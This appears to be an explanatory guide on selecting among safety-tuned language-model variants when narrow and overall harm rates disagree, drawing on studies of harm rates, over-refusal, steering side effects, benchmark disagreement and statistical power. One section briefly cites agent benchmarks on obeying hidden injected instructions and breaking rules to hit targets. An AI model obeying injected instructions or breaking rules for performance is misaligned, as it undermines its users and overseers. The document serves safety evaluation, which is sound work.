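# Choosing among safety-tuned models when target-category and overall harm results disagree

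## The decision and the terms it uses

To stop a language model from helping with some kind of harm, such as harassment, a developer trains it further on harmful requests of that kind paired with acceptable replies. This is called safety tuning. It usually produces several candidate versions, or variants, because the developer tries different training examples, saves the model at different points in training, and perhaps attaches a filter. The developer can release only one variant, but in testing, one gives the fewest harmful answers to harassment requests and another gives the fewest across all kinds of harm.

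In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) published results for twelve safety-tuned variants, among which the target-category and overall results disagree. They first tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, to be helpful with no regard for safety. They then tuned that model for safety in twelve ways, combining each of four written codes of conduct with each of three selections of harmful requests (a broad mix, harassment only, illegal acts only). The codes set out consequentialist, deontological and virtue ethics, plus a "Subordinate" ethic in which the AI serves human authority. A larger model rewrote harmful replies to fit each code. Among the four variants whose safety examples all concerned harassment, the Virtuous one did best on harassment and the Consequentialist one did best overall.

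### Three rates

A variant's harm rate is the share of harmful test requests to which it gives a harmful answer. The target category is the kind of harm that the tuning was meant to reduce, in this case harassment, and the target harm rate covers only requests in that category. Del Pinal and colleagues gave each variant 21 harassment requests, five times each. The Virtuous variant gave 1 harmful answer in 105, a target harm rate of 1.0%, and the Consequentialist variant gave 3, or 2.9%.

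The broad harm rate is a weighted average across many categories, with the weights stated. On 240 requests in six categories from HarmBench, a public collection, the Consequentialist variant had a broad harm rate of 18.5% and the Virtuous variant 22.0%. Every request counted equally, so each category's weight depended on how many of its requests the test happened to include. Harassment had a weight of just under 9%, and misinformation, with 54 requests, had more than 22%.

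Both rates depend on the judge, meaning the model, rubric and cut-off used to label an answer harmful or safe. Here the judge was Claude Sonnet 4 with a short written rubric.

The benign refusal rate, or over-refusal, is the share of harmless requests that a variant refuses. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured it for 21 models that anyone can download. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the requests in OR-Bench, a test set of harmless requests that look risky. One of these requests asked for help with a website for debatable content, with a focus on free speech. The table of harm rates from Del Pinal and colleagues omits this third rate. This omission matters because a variant that refused everything would score zero on the other two.

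### The vocabulary of screening

Medicine has established terms for tests that make two kinds of error. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people for a condition that 100 of them have. The prevalence, or share of people with the condition, is 10%. A blood test gives each person a score, and the clinic flags everyone above a cut-off. The figures below are invented.

| Cut-off | Flagged, of the 100 with the condition | Flagged, of the 900 without it | Sensitivity | Specificity |
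|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 27 | 60% | 97% |
| Middle | 80 | 90 | 80% | 90% |
| Low | 90 | 180 | 90% | 80% |

Sensitivity is the share of cases that the test catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. Each row is an operating point, a pair of error rates at which the clinic could run the test. At the middle cut-off, the test misses 20% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of non-cases. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of cases caught against the share of non-cases flagged at every possible cut-off.

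Moving along that curve always trades sensitivity against specificity. Anyone above the high cut-off is also above the low one, so lowering the cut-off can only add people to the flagged group, and some of them will be healthy. *Screening for Alcohol Problems*, a review of tests for alcohol use disorders, gives the example of the AUDIT questionnaire, where lowering the cut-off from 8 points to 4 can raise sensitivity, but the clinician has to balance that against specificity.

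Combining the two numbers into overall accuracy, the share of people whom the test classifies correctly, can mislead when a condition is rare, because accuracy then depends mostly on specificity. At the middle cut-off, the test's accuracy is 89%, but a clinic that declared everyone healthy without testing would score 90%.

The chance that a flagged person has the condition also depends on prevalence. At the middle cut-off, 80 of the 170 flagged people have it, nearly half. If only 10 people in the 1,000 had it, the same test would catch 8 of them and flag 99 healthy people, so about one in thirteen flagged people would have the condition. This arithmetic holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, which is safe only while the case mix, the proportions of easy and hard cases, stays the same. In medicine, the error of assuming that it does is called spectrum bias.

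### From patients to requests

These terms also apply to a safety-tuned model. A harmful request is a case and a safe answer to it is a detection, so sensitivity is 100% minus the harm rate. The Virtuous variant has a sensitivity of 99% for harassment and 78% for harm overall. A harmless request is a non-case and refusing it is a false alarm, so specificity is 100% minus the benign refusal rate. Prevalence is the share of requests in real use that are harmful. A test set such as HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so it can't be used to estimate prevalence.

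Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use a narrower mapping, in which only a refusal counts as a detection. From the share of unsafe requests refused (H) and the share of safe requests refused (FA) they compute two quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. d′ measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and c measures reluctance to refuse, so a lower c means more refusals of both safe and unsafe requests. In the screening table, all three rows have a d′ of about 2.1 because the blood test is equally good at every cut-off, while c falls from 0.81 to 0.22 to −0.22 as the clinic flags more people. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same model to systems that take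 pictures as well as text, and calls c the refusal threshold.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested which of the two quantities changes with the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's request. They ran 13 models under eight families of prompt at three levels of clarity. As the prompts went from vague to explicit with a fallback rule, average c fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. The choice of model, however, made a very large difference to d′. So rewording the prompt mostly moves a model along something like its own ROC curve, while changing the model moves the developer to a different curve. I would not rely on the exact shapes of the curves, because they assume two bell-shaped distributions of equal width and, in the paper's words, "are not empirical threshold sweeps", and because three of the models answered only 28 to 30 requests.

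### Where the comparison breaks down

A filter with an adjustable score has an ROC curve, and a team that moves its threshold can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms. This trade-off need not hold between two separately trained variants. Each may refuse requests that the other answers, and one can have both fewer misses and fewer false alarms. Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* plots a classifier that gives a score as a curve and one that gives only a yes or no as a single point on the same chart, so a set of variants appears as scattered points.

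Across their 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.03). On OR-Bench, Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of harmful ones, while the rates for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.80% and 0.16%. The 21 models are unrelated and come from many developers, though, and variants of one model probably differ less.

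When a developer's new model handles harmful requests better than its predecessor, it may refuse harmless ones either less or more often. OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model improved on GPT-5.6 Sol both in handling unsafe requests and in avoiding needless refusals. Anthropic found that on cyber-related test cases Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. A team cannot know in advance which pattern its own variants will follow, so it has to measure both safety on harmful requests and over-refusal. Anthropic gives rates for both in its summary of Claude Opus 5.

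The mapping also fits poorly because a blood test is either positive or negative, whereas a model can answer a harmful request safely without refusing it, by giving general information or pointing to a legal alternative. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) tested training for such replies. They built two variants at OpenAI that differed, as far as possible, only in safety training. They rewarded the first for correct refusals and the second for the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, so that an unsafe reply scored zero and a bare refusal scored low. Human reviewers rated 90% of the second variant's replies safe, against 87% of the first's. They found the second more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the first more helpful in 30%. This is better evidence than the 21-model audit that variants can avoid the trade-off, since the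 two shared an architecture and nearly all of their training. Even so, the second variant did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit acts, one category among several.

Whether such replies count as detections depends on the judge. Del Pinal and colleagues' rubric counts a redirection or a purely general answer as safe. Gupta and Tanwisuth count safe help and clarifying questions as non-refusals, so these replies are misses when the request is unsafe. A variant that redirects well would look excellent in the first study and poor in the second, so a team should not directly compare sensitivities from two such studies.

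A safe answer may not reflect any recognition of harm. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 answers from fairly small models in Chinese and Hindi settings, all of which a judge had labelled non-harmful. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while in 51.5% the model had declined because of the language or failed to produce anything usable. Tuning that damages a model could lower its harm rate in the same way, and the benign refusal rate might not reveal the damage, since a garbled reply to a harmless request is not a refusal either.

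What counts as a case is also a matter of judgment, because no test settles whether a request is harmful the way a biopsy can usually settle whether a patient has cancer. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 two versions of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The model answered the version that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one, though the information requested was the same. Someone has to decide whether the first version belongs in the harmful set, the harmless set or neither, and that decision changes both error rates.

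### Dominated variants and the order of work

Some variants drop out before anyone has to weigh one harm against another. A variant is dominated if another equals or beats it on every measure and beats it on at least one. Take three of the harassment-tuned variants from Del Pinal and colleagues:

| Variant | Target harm rate | Broad harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 1.0% | 22.0% |
| Consequentialist | 2.9% | 18.5% |
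| Deontological | 3.8% | 22.8% |

The Deontological variant is worse than both of the others on both measures, so on these figures a team has no reason to ship it, however much it cares about harassment relative to everything else. Each of the remaining two is better than the other on one measure. The choice between them depends on how serious each kind of error is and how common each kind of request is, so any decision rule needs both as inputs.

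The elimination of the Deontological variant is provisional. On harassment, it differs from the Consequentialist variant by only one answer in 105, and the dominance holds only for the measures in the table. If the Deontological variant turned out to refuse the fewest harmless requests, it would be a candidate again.

A team first confirms that the difference between its variants is more than noise, because a difference that vanishes on retesting is no basis for a choice. It then checks that the test prompts resemble what users will send, combines the categories into one broad rate, and counts refusals of harmless requests. After that, it chooses a variant and publishes the choice with the figures behind it. The team needs to set the weights for the broad rate before it sees the results. Of the six HarmBench categories, the Virtuous variant has the lower harm rate in three and the Consequentialist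 variant in the other three, so a team that sets the weights afterwards can give either variant the lower broad rate.

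## When narrow and overall safety results disagree

Del Pinal and colleagues wanted to know whether training a model to behave well in one narrow area would make it behave well elsewhere. Earlier work had found that training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly more broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers weren't trying to compare candidates for release, but they tested every variant on the same six kinds of harm, whatever its training examples had covered. Their results therefore also show how far a target measure can differ from an overall one.

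### Twelve variants of one small model

The team started with Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, and trained it on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, to make it helpful. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of the HarmBench requests. The team then trained each variant on 1,000 more examples, half ordinary helpful exchanges and half safety examples. Only the safety examples differed between variants.

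The unguarded model wrote the harmful replies that became safety examples. Hermes 3 405B, a much larger model with little safety training, then criticised and rewrote each reply over three rounds. For a request about ruining a co-worker's reputation, the Consequentialist and Deontological rewrites both decline to help, but the first focuses on the damage to the co-worker and the team, and the second on the co-worker's dignity. The codes differ mainly in their reasons for refusing, so one might expect the resulting variants to have similar harm rates.

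Each narrow variant's 500 safety requests all came from a single category. The team also screened each narrow set for one other category, so that at least one part of the test would be new to the variant. They dropped 2 of 700 candidate harassment requests because these touched on chemical or biological matters, and found no misinformation among 700 requests about illegal acts.

Five answers to each of the 240 test requests make 1,200 answers per variant. The team left out HarmBench's copyright requests, on which even the broadly tuned variants did badly. The harm rates, in percent, were:

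| Safety examples | Code | Harassment | Illegal acts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment only | Virtuous | 1.0 | 17.4 | 22.0 |
| | Consequentialist | 2.9 | 12.5 | 18.5 |
| | Deontological | 3.8 | 13.2 | 22.8 |
| | Subordinate | 17.1 | 22.3 | 35.8 |
| Illegal acts only | Virtuous | 0.0 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| | Consequentialist | 10.5 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| | Deontological | 8.6 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| | Subordinate | 20.0 | 13.6 | 19.4 |
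| Broad mix | Virtuous | 1.0 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| | Consequentialist | 3.8 | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| | Deontological | 1.0 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| | Subordinate | 10.5 | 12.1 | 15.8 |
| None (starting model) | | 85.7 | 93.2 | 92.1 |

In the harassment-tuned group, the Virtuous variant does best on harassment, the target category, but the Consequentialist variant does best overall. The rates by category show why. The number of test requests is in brackets.

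| Category | Virtuous, harassment-tuned | Consequentialist, harassment-tuned | Consequentialist, illegal-tuned | Deontological, illegal-tuned | Virtuous, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological (42) | 44.3 | 31.9 | 8.6 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| Cybercrime (52) | 37.3 | 24.2 | 15.4 | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| Harassment (21) | 1.0 | 2.9 | 10.5 | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| General harm (18) | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
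| Illegal acts (53) | 17.4 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| Misinformation (54) | 9.3 | 18.9 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 4.1 |

When the results are converted to counts, the harassment-tuned Virtuous variant gave 264 harmful answers and the Consequentialist one gave 222. The Virtuous variant gave 73 more harmful answers than the Consequentialist one on chemical and biological requests, cybercrime and illegal acts combined, and 31 fewer in the remaining categories. Harassment accounts for only two of that 31-answer difference.

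Among the four variants tuned on illegal acts, the Virtuous one does best on both measures, so a team choosing from them would face a conflict only over second place. The Consequentialist variant has a lower harm rate than the Deontological one on the target category (8.3% against 9.8%) but a higher rate overall (13.3% against 10.2%). Most of the overall gap comes from misinformation, the category the team had screened for, where the Consequentialist variant gave 25 more harmful answers out of a net difference of 37.

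These reversals are modest. In each narrow group, the target and overall rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent variants, and the Subordinate variant ranks last on both. A team that used the target measure to discard its worst candidate would have discarded the worst one overall in both groups.

The target measure does much worse at comparing variants with different training data. On the 21 harassment requests, the broadly tuned Virtuous variant and the harassment-tuned variant each gave one harmful answer out of 105. Overall, the Virtuous variant gave 53 harmful answers and the harassment-tuned variant gave 264. A team that tested only for harassment could not have told them apart and might have shipped the one that gave about five times as many harmful answers.

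Concentrating the safety examples on one category also did little to improve results in that category. The total number of safety examples was the same throughout, so each narrow variant has a broad counterpart with the same code and far fewer examples of the target category. In seven of the eight pairs, the broad variant did at least as well on the narrow variant's target. The exception is the Consequentialist code on harassment, where the narrow variant did better by one answer. A variant tuned on illegal acts had the lowest harassment rate, 0.0%. The harassment differences are weak evidence because they come from only 21 requests, but the illegal-acts results come from 53, and there the broad variant did at least as well under all four codes. One possible reason is that the training and test requests came from different collections, so a narrow variant may have learned a notion of illegality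 specific to the training collection.

Del Pinal and colleagues report that the harassment-tuned Consequentialist variant is significantly safer overall than the other three in its group, but their test counts the five answers to each request as if they were independent. They also used only one small model family and two narrow categories, and trained a single adapter (a small set of added weights) for each variant. In the other two groups, the Consequentialist variant does not lead. The table is good evidence that target and overall results can disagree, but weak evidence that consequentialist training examples generalise best.

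### Steering against a trait

Variants can also differ in the value of an adjustable setting. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) audited preventative steering, a method for keeping a trait such as sycophancy out of a model during fine-tuning. A model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can find a direction in them, called a persona vector, that goes with a given trait. Preventative steering adds this vector to the activations while the model trains on data that displays the trait. Because the vector already moves the activations toward the trait, training doesn't need to change the model's weights to do so. The developer removes the vector after training, which should leave a model that shows less of the trait.

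The method audited here targets sycophancy, a trait that can appear in an answer to any request, rather than a category of harm such as harassment, which a user asks for. The audit therefore addresses a more general question than the Mistral study does: whether success against one unwanted behaviour indicates how a model handles harmful requests. Earlier researchers had recommended the method because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but they had not looked at refusals.

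The audit covered two traits, sycophancy and hallucination, in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. For each trait and model, the team trained versions at steering strengths from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25, where 0 means ordinary fine-tuning on the trait data. They measured the trait, and also harmful compliance on HarmBench, StrongREJECT (which scores how willingly and specifically a model answers harmful requests) and the unsafe prompts from XSTest.

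Steering reduced sycophancy on all three models, most on Llama, where the trait score ended at 27.9%. The safety benchmark results did not all change in the same way. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in percent, from steering strength 0 to 3.

| Model | HarmBench | XSTest unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 → 11.9 | 8.5 → about 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 → 14 | slight rise |
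| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 → 48 | 42 → 59 |

Both Qwen models improved on StrongREJECT, the smaller from 17% to 5% and the larger from 67% to 61%. Someone who steered the 14B model to be less sycophantic and checked only HarmBench would have concluded that safety had not changed, but the model's compliance with unsafe prompts on XSTest had risen by 17 points.

Steering against hallucination had a much larger and mostly beneficial effect. Attack success on HarmBench fell from 61.0% to 22.0% on Llama, from 72.3% to 4.4% on the smaller Qwen and from 91.2% to 6.3% on the larger. Yet the intervention was disappointing on its own target. Hallucination barely changed on Llama, where it was 94.6% at full strength, and stayed at 70% or more on both Qwen models. The XSTest results were also less favourable again, as compliance levelled off at roughly 25–30% on the smaller Qwen and 37–43% on the larger, while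 HarmBench and StrongREJECT results approached zero.

Part of that gain only made up for safety lost during fine-tuning. Before any steering, Llama versions fine-tuned on the hallucination data had an attack success rate of 61%, compared with 8% for those fine-tuned on the sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues infer that fine-tuning on the hallucination data itself weakens refusal and that the steering may largely counteract this effect.

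Each result in the audit comes from a single training run, and the authors report no confidence intervals. For the 14B model, they also scaled the choice of layer from the 7B model instead of searching for the best one. Drops of 39 to 85 points on three models are unlikely to be noise, but the sycophancy shifts of two to four points on Llama could easily be. The 17-point rise on the 14B model is therefore the best single piece of evidence for a real conflict between benchmarks.

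### Test sets and models in different orders

Two overall harm rates for the same model can disagree solely because they were measured on different prompts. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless material and then gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts from four sources. After training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B had a harm rate well below its starting model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent, even though the same judge, Llama Guard 3, scored both sets. On all 1,840 prompts together, the checkpoint that was best at maths had a harm rate of 6.93%, compared with 5.11% for the starting model.

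The two sets differ in content. SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts across 44 fine-grained categories. To build BeaverTails-Intent, the researchers had GPT-4o sort prompts into innocuous, dual-use and harmful, then randomly drew 500 from those labeled harmful, which left out the ambiguous cases. A model that becomes more careful with ambiguous requests and less careful with blatantly harmful ones would produce this reversal, but the study did not test this explanation.

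Collections also differ in what they count as harm. CatQA has 11 categories, including political campaigning and tailored financial advice, neither of which is among the six categories in the Mistral study. An "overall" harm rate therefore depends on the chosen mix of categories, and two accurate rates for the same model can differ.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, gives an idea of how common such disagreement is. It compares how benchmarks with the same label rank models. The rankings correlate consistently for capabilities, but for refusal, safety detection and bias the correlations are often near zero or negative. The authors do not take this as proof that the benchmarks are poorly constructed, because a concept like bias may have several parts that vary independently. Either way, a team with one benchmark labelled "refusal" can't assume that another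 with the same label would rank its models similarly.

Rankings change most among candidates of similar quality. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks 13 models under a range of harm benchmarks and scoring methods. The six most stable models had rank standard deviations of at most 0.78, while the seven in the middle and upper middle of the order had 1.30 to 2.57. The three least stable were two models fine-tuned for finance, one of which moved across nine rank positions, and one fine-tuned for medicine. Variants of one model are usually similar in quality, so a developer's shortlist probably resembles the unstable middle more than the ends.

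Safety results disagree most for agents, which are models that use tools and take actions. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks on request. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to hit a performance target. Grok 4.20 scored worst on AgentHarm (0.74) and ODCV-Bench (0.67) but best on AgentDojo (0.40). Claude Opus 4.6 scored best on ODCV-Bench (0.12) but tied for worst on AgentDojo (1.00).

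To summarise agreement among all four rankings, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W. Add up each model's ranks across the benchmarks. If every benchmark gives the same order, the best model has a very low total and the worst a very high one, so the totals spread as widely as they can. If the orders conflict, the totals bunch together. Leaving aside a correction for ties,

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

where m is the number of benchmarks, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of squared differences between the models' totals and the average total. W is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when the totals are all equal. The result was W = 0.10. Four rankings with no relation to each other would give 1/m, or 0.25, on average, so 0.10 is no sign of agreement whatever. The p-value of 0.94 says the same thing: unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time.

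That figure should be discounted somewhat. W was calculated from the 11 models with complete results, and ten of those scored exactly zero on InjecAgent, so one of the four rankings is almost all ties. AgentHarm used 50 tasks, so a single task separates a score of 0.04 from one of 0.06. But noise cannot explain all of the disagreement, because AgentDojo's four well-populated settings (banking, Slack, travel and a general workspace) ranked the models similarly, with pairwise correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. The benchmarks also test different failings in models from different developers, so near-zero agreement among them does not mean that sibling variants' rankings on two kinds of harmful request will be unrelated, and in the Mistral study they clearly were not.

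Such data are weak evidence of a trade-off. The strongest relation that Li and colleagues found was a correlation of −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, which would suggest that models better at resisting hidden instructions break rules more often. It was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing six pairs. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, two safety measures had a rank correlation of −0.64 across the first seven models but +0.02 once the panel had grown to 18. Most developers have fewer than 18 variants, so they should be slow to conclude that progress on their target causes losses elsewhere.

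### Why safety training spreads unevenly

The most obvious cause of disagreement is the training data. The Mistral study isolates this cause well because it varied the selection of requests while keeping the starting model, the code and the number of examples fixed. Under the Virtuous code, training on harassment requests alone instead of the broad mix raised the harm rate on chemical and biological requests from 8.6% to 44.3%. The gap between the best and worst categories was about 12 points in the unguarded starting model, under 8 in the broadly tuned Virtuous variant and 43 in the harassment-tuned one.

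A model trained for safety by reinforcement learning shows a similar pattern. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computing effort an attacker needs to get harmful answers from Qwen3-4B and from its safety-trained version, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. Safety training helped most with harassment, misinformation and general harm. For cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and illegal activities, an attacker with a sustained computing budget got harmful output more efficiently from the safety-trained version than from the original. The paper suggests that uneven training data is the likely reason, since some categories in safety datasets have more than three times the coverage of others.

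The categories divide the same way as they did between the two leading harassment-tuned Mistral variants, with the Virtuous one stronger on the first three and weaker on the rest. Perhaps training against offensive or false speech carries over more readily to other kinds of speech than to practical know-how. Two small models are weak evidence for that, but the pattern suggests that a team tuning against harassment should first check how its model handles requests for harmful know-how.

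Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, looked for gaps between categories across 121 models and 46 tests. In their safety-alignment tests, models scored an average of 16.8 points higher in their best category than in their worst. Grok 3 scored above 90 in two safety categories of one test and below 70 in three others. For resistance to jailbreaks, where the categories are mostly styles of attack, the average gap was 47.0 points. *aiXamine* compares this to overfitting, suggesting that models learn to refuse the risky patterns in their training data without learning what makes them risky. This is plausible, but the averages cannot establish it. The best and worst of several noisy scores always differ somewhat, and the study did not have the training data for most of these models.

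The Virtuous and Consequentialist variants were trained on the same 500 harassment requests and differed only in the wording of the replies, so the requests cannot be the whole explanation. Del Pinal and colleagues suspect that an ethical code generalises well when the model has already learned, from its original training text, a solid picture of a character who holds it. To see whether their variants had taken on such characters, they asked each one whether it would endorse 360 statements about ethics. They scored each variant by its shift towards its own ethic, relative to the starting model, minus its average shift towards the other three. Among harassment-tuned variants, the Consequentialist scored 45.1 points, the Deontological 44.1 and the Virtuous 9.3.

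If a strong character made models safer in new areas, the first two should have done about equally well overall, and clearly better than the third. But overall harm rates were 22.8% for the Deontological variant and 22.0% for the Virtuous one. The Virtuous variant shifted little partly because the starting model already endorsed 93% of the virtue-ethics statements. Even so, these figures give little support to the idea that character explains how well safety generalizes. It remains unclear why one code generalized better than another.

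Work on the insides of models offers a different kind of explanation. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, separated what a model registers about harm in general from what it registers about one category. For each of CatQA's 11 categories they took the average difference in activations between harmful prompts and closely matched harmless ones, such as a plan for growing cannabis and a plan for growing tomatoes. Call this difference v. They computed the same difference over all categories pooled, scaled it to length one, and called it ĝ. The category's own signal is what remains after removing the general part:

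r = v − (v · ĝ)ĝ

They then added r to the activations while the model processed harmless instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the signal for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of these instructions labelled harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but the model refused only 1.0% of the time. The signal for illegal activity raised that share by only 5.1 points, and the model refused 7.1% of the time. So recognising a kind of harm is partly separate from refusing it, and the link between the two varies by category. Training that strengthens the link for harassment could leave it weak for malware.

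The pattern also varies by model. The order of categories by their effect on harm labels was nearly the same in all three models tested, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97, but the order by effect on refusals was less consistent, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. A team therefore cannot assume its own model will have the weak spots found in Mistral or Qwen. The three models were of similar size, and Park and colleagues detected refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I cannot", which would miss a tactful redirection.

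Some interventions change refusal without being aimed at it, as the hallucination steering did. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how often steering one behaviour alters another. They steered three models towards each of about 50 behaviours, this time while the models were answering rather than during training, and scored the answers on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect. Often, steering towards one behaviour changed a second, but steering towards the second either didn't change the first or changed it in the opposite direction. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

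Developers sometimes check a steering vector by measuring its similarity to the direction associated with refusal, assuming that a dissimilar vector won't affect refusal. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that similarity and the measured effect on refusal. Their forecasting method, which models how the steering propagates through the network, correctly predicted the direction of the flagged side effects 68–78% of the time. The method is useful for deciding what to test, but it is wrong about a quarter of the time, so it can't replace running the safety benchmarks.

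### How far narrow tuning carries over

The main finding of the Mistral study, however, is that narrow safety training also reduces harm well outside the target category. All eight narrow variants were far safer overall than the starting model. Even the weakest, the Subordinate variant tuned on harassment, cut the overall harm rate from 92.1% to 35.8%. The screened categories improved too. Variants tuned on harassment gave harmful answers to between 31.9% and 44.3% of chemical and biological requests, down from 97.6%, although their safety examples included no such requests. Variants tuned on illegal acts cut the harm rate for misinformation from 90.7% to between 13.3% and 28.9%.

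A good result on the target category is decent evidence that a tuned variant is safer overall than an untuned model. It is much weaker evidence about which of several tuned variants is safest, because they all share the large gain from tuning and differ only in what is left. It is also weak evidence for developers who start from a model that already has safety training. They have less to gain from the shared effect, and some categories can get worse, as happened with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL.

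Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, offer a reason for the wide spread. They identified the weights that contribute most to harmful answers, excluded any that also matter for ordinary tasks, and set the remaining ones to zero. Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights in this way sharply reduced harmful answers, even under attacks designed to get past refusals, and left most other abilities largely intact. Weights found using one kind of harm also mattered for others. For instance, removing those found using malware requests substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. To rule out overlap between categories as the cause, the team excluded requests that belonged to both, such as those for malware that steals personal data.

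If different harms depend on the same weights, training against one should weaken the others, as happened in the Mistral variants. But the weights are only partly shared, which allows for the category differences that Park and colleagues found. There is also a gap between the two studies, because Orgad and colleagues found this compact, removable set of weights mainly in models that had already been through safety training. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which lacks explicit safety training, showed no such set once the researchers disabled its refusals. In checkpoints of another model, OLMo-3-7B, the separation between harmful and ordinary abilities seen up to and including supervised fine-tuning depended largely on refusal.

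Del Pinal and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on an unguarded Mistral model, so their variants may simply have learned a general habit of declining rather than a change to shared machinery. Such a habit would lower the harm rate in every category, but it would also make the variants refuse harmless requests. The models that Orgad and colleagues altered did refuse harmless requests more often, including ordinary questions about personal finance.

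## Checking that the disagreement is not measurement error

A disagreement needs explaining only if it is real, and chance alone can produce one. Suppose a team tests four variants with identical true harm rates on two separate sets of requests. The variant with the lowest measured harm rate will differ between the sets about three times in four. With ten variants, it will differ about nine times in ten. So different winners on the target category and overall are not enough to show that the variants' true harm rates differ.

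### How little 21 prompts can show

On harassment, the Virtuous variant gave 1 harmful answer in 105 and the Consequentialist variant gave 3. Even if all 105 answers from each variant were independent, two variants with the same true rate would differ by at least this much about 62% of the time. The answers are not independent, because each variant answered only 21 prompts, five times each, and a model that gives a harmful answer to a prompt once is likely to do so again. The Consequentialist variant's three harmful answers could all come from one prompt.

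Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers for this reason. The damage depends on ρ, the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If a variant answers n prompts K times each, its answers carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

nK / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

In Miller's worked example, prompts range evenly from those a model always passes to those it always fails, which makes ρ one third. On that assumption, the 105 answers give as much information as 45 independent ones, and repeating the 21 prompts more times could never raise that above 63 independent answers.

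A measured rate of zero is also uncertain. The Virtuous variant tuned on illegal acts gave no harmful answers about harassment. If each of the 21 prompts counts as one trial, the 95% upper limit on the true rate p is 13.3%, from (1 − p)²¹ = 0.05. Treating all 105 answers as independent lowers the limit to 2.8%, and the right figure lies somewhere between the two.

To work out how many prompts would be enough, a team first fixes two error rates. It usually accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference where there is none, and asks for an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real difference of a given size. For true rates p₁ and p₂, each variant then needs about this many independent prompts:

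n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 1% and 3%, that is 7.85 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765 prompts, which is 36 times as many as the test had. The Python library described in *evalci* (2026) does this calculation and can simulate cases where the same prompts are hard for both models.

The formula is for variants tested on separate sets of prompts. When both answer the same prompts, the team can compare their results on each one, and prompts that both pass or both fail do not affect the difference between their failure rates. Let b be the share of prompts that only the first variant fails, and c the share that only the second fails. The expression in square brackets then becomes b + c − (b − c)². In the best case, the 3% variant fails every prompt that the 1% variant fails, and the requirement falls to about 385 prompts. If the two variants' failures are independent,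 pairing does not reduce the number of prompts needed.

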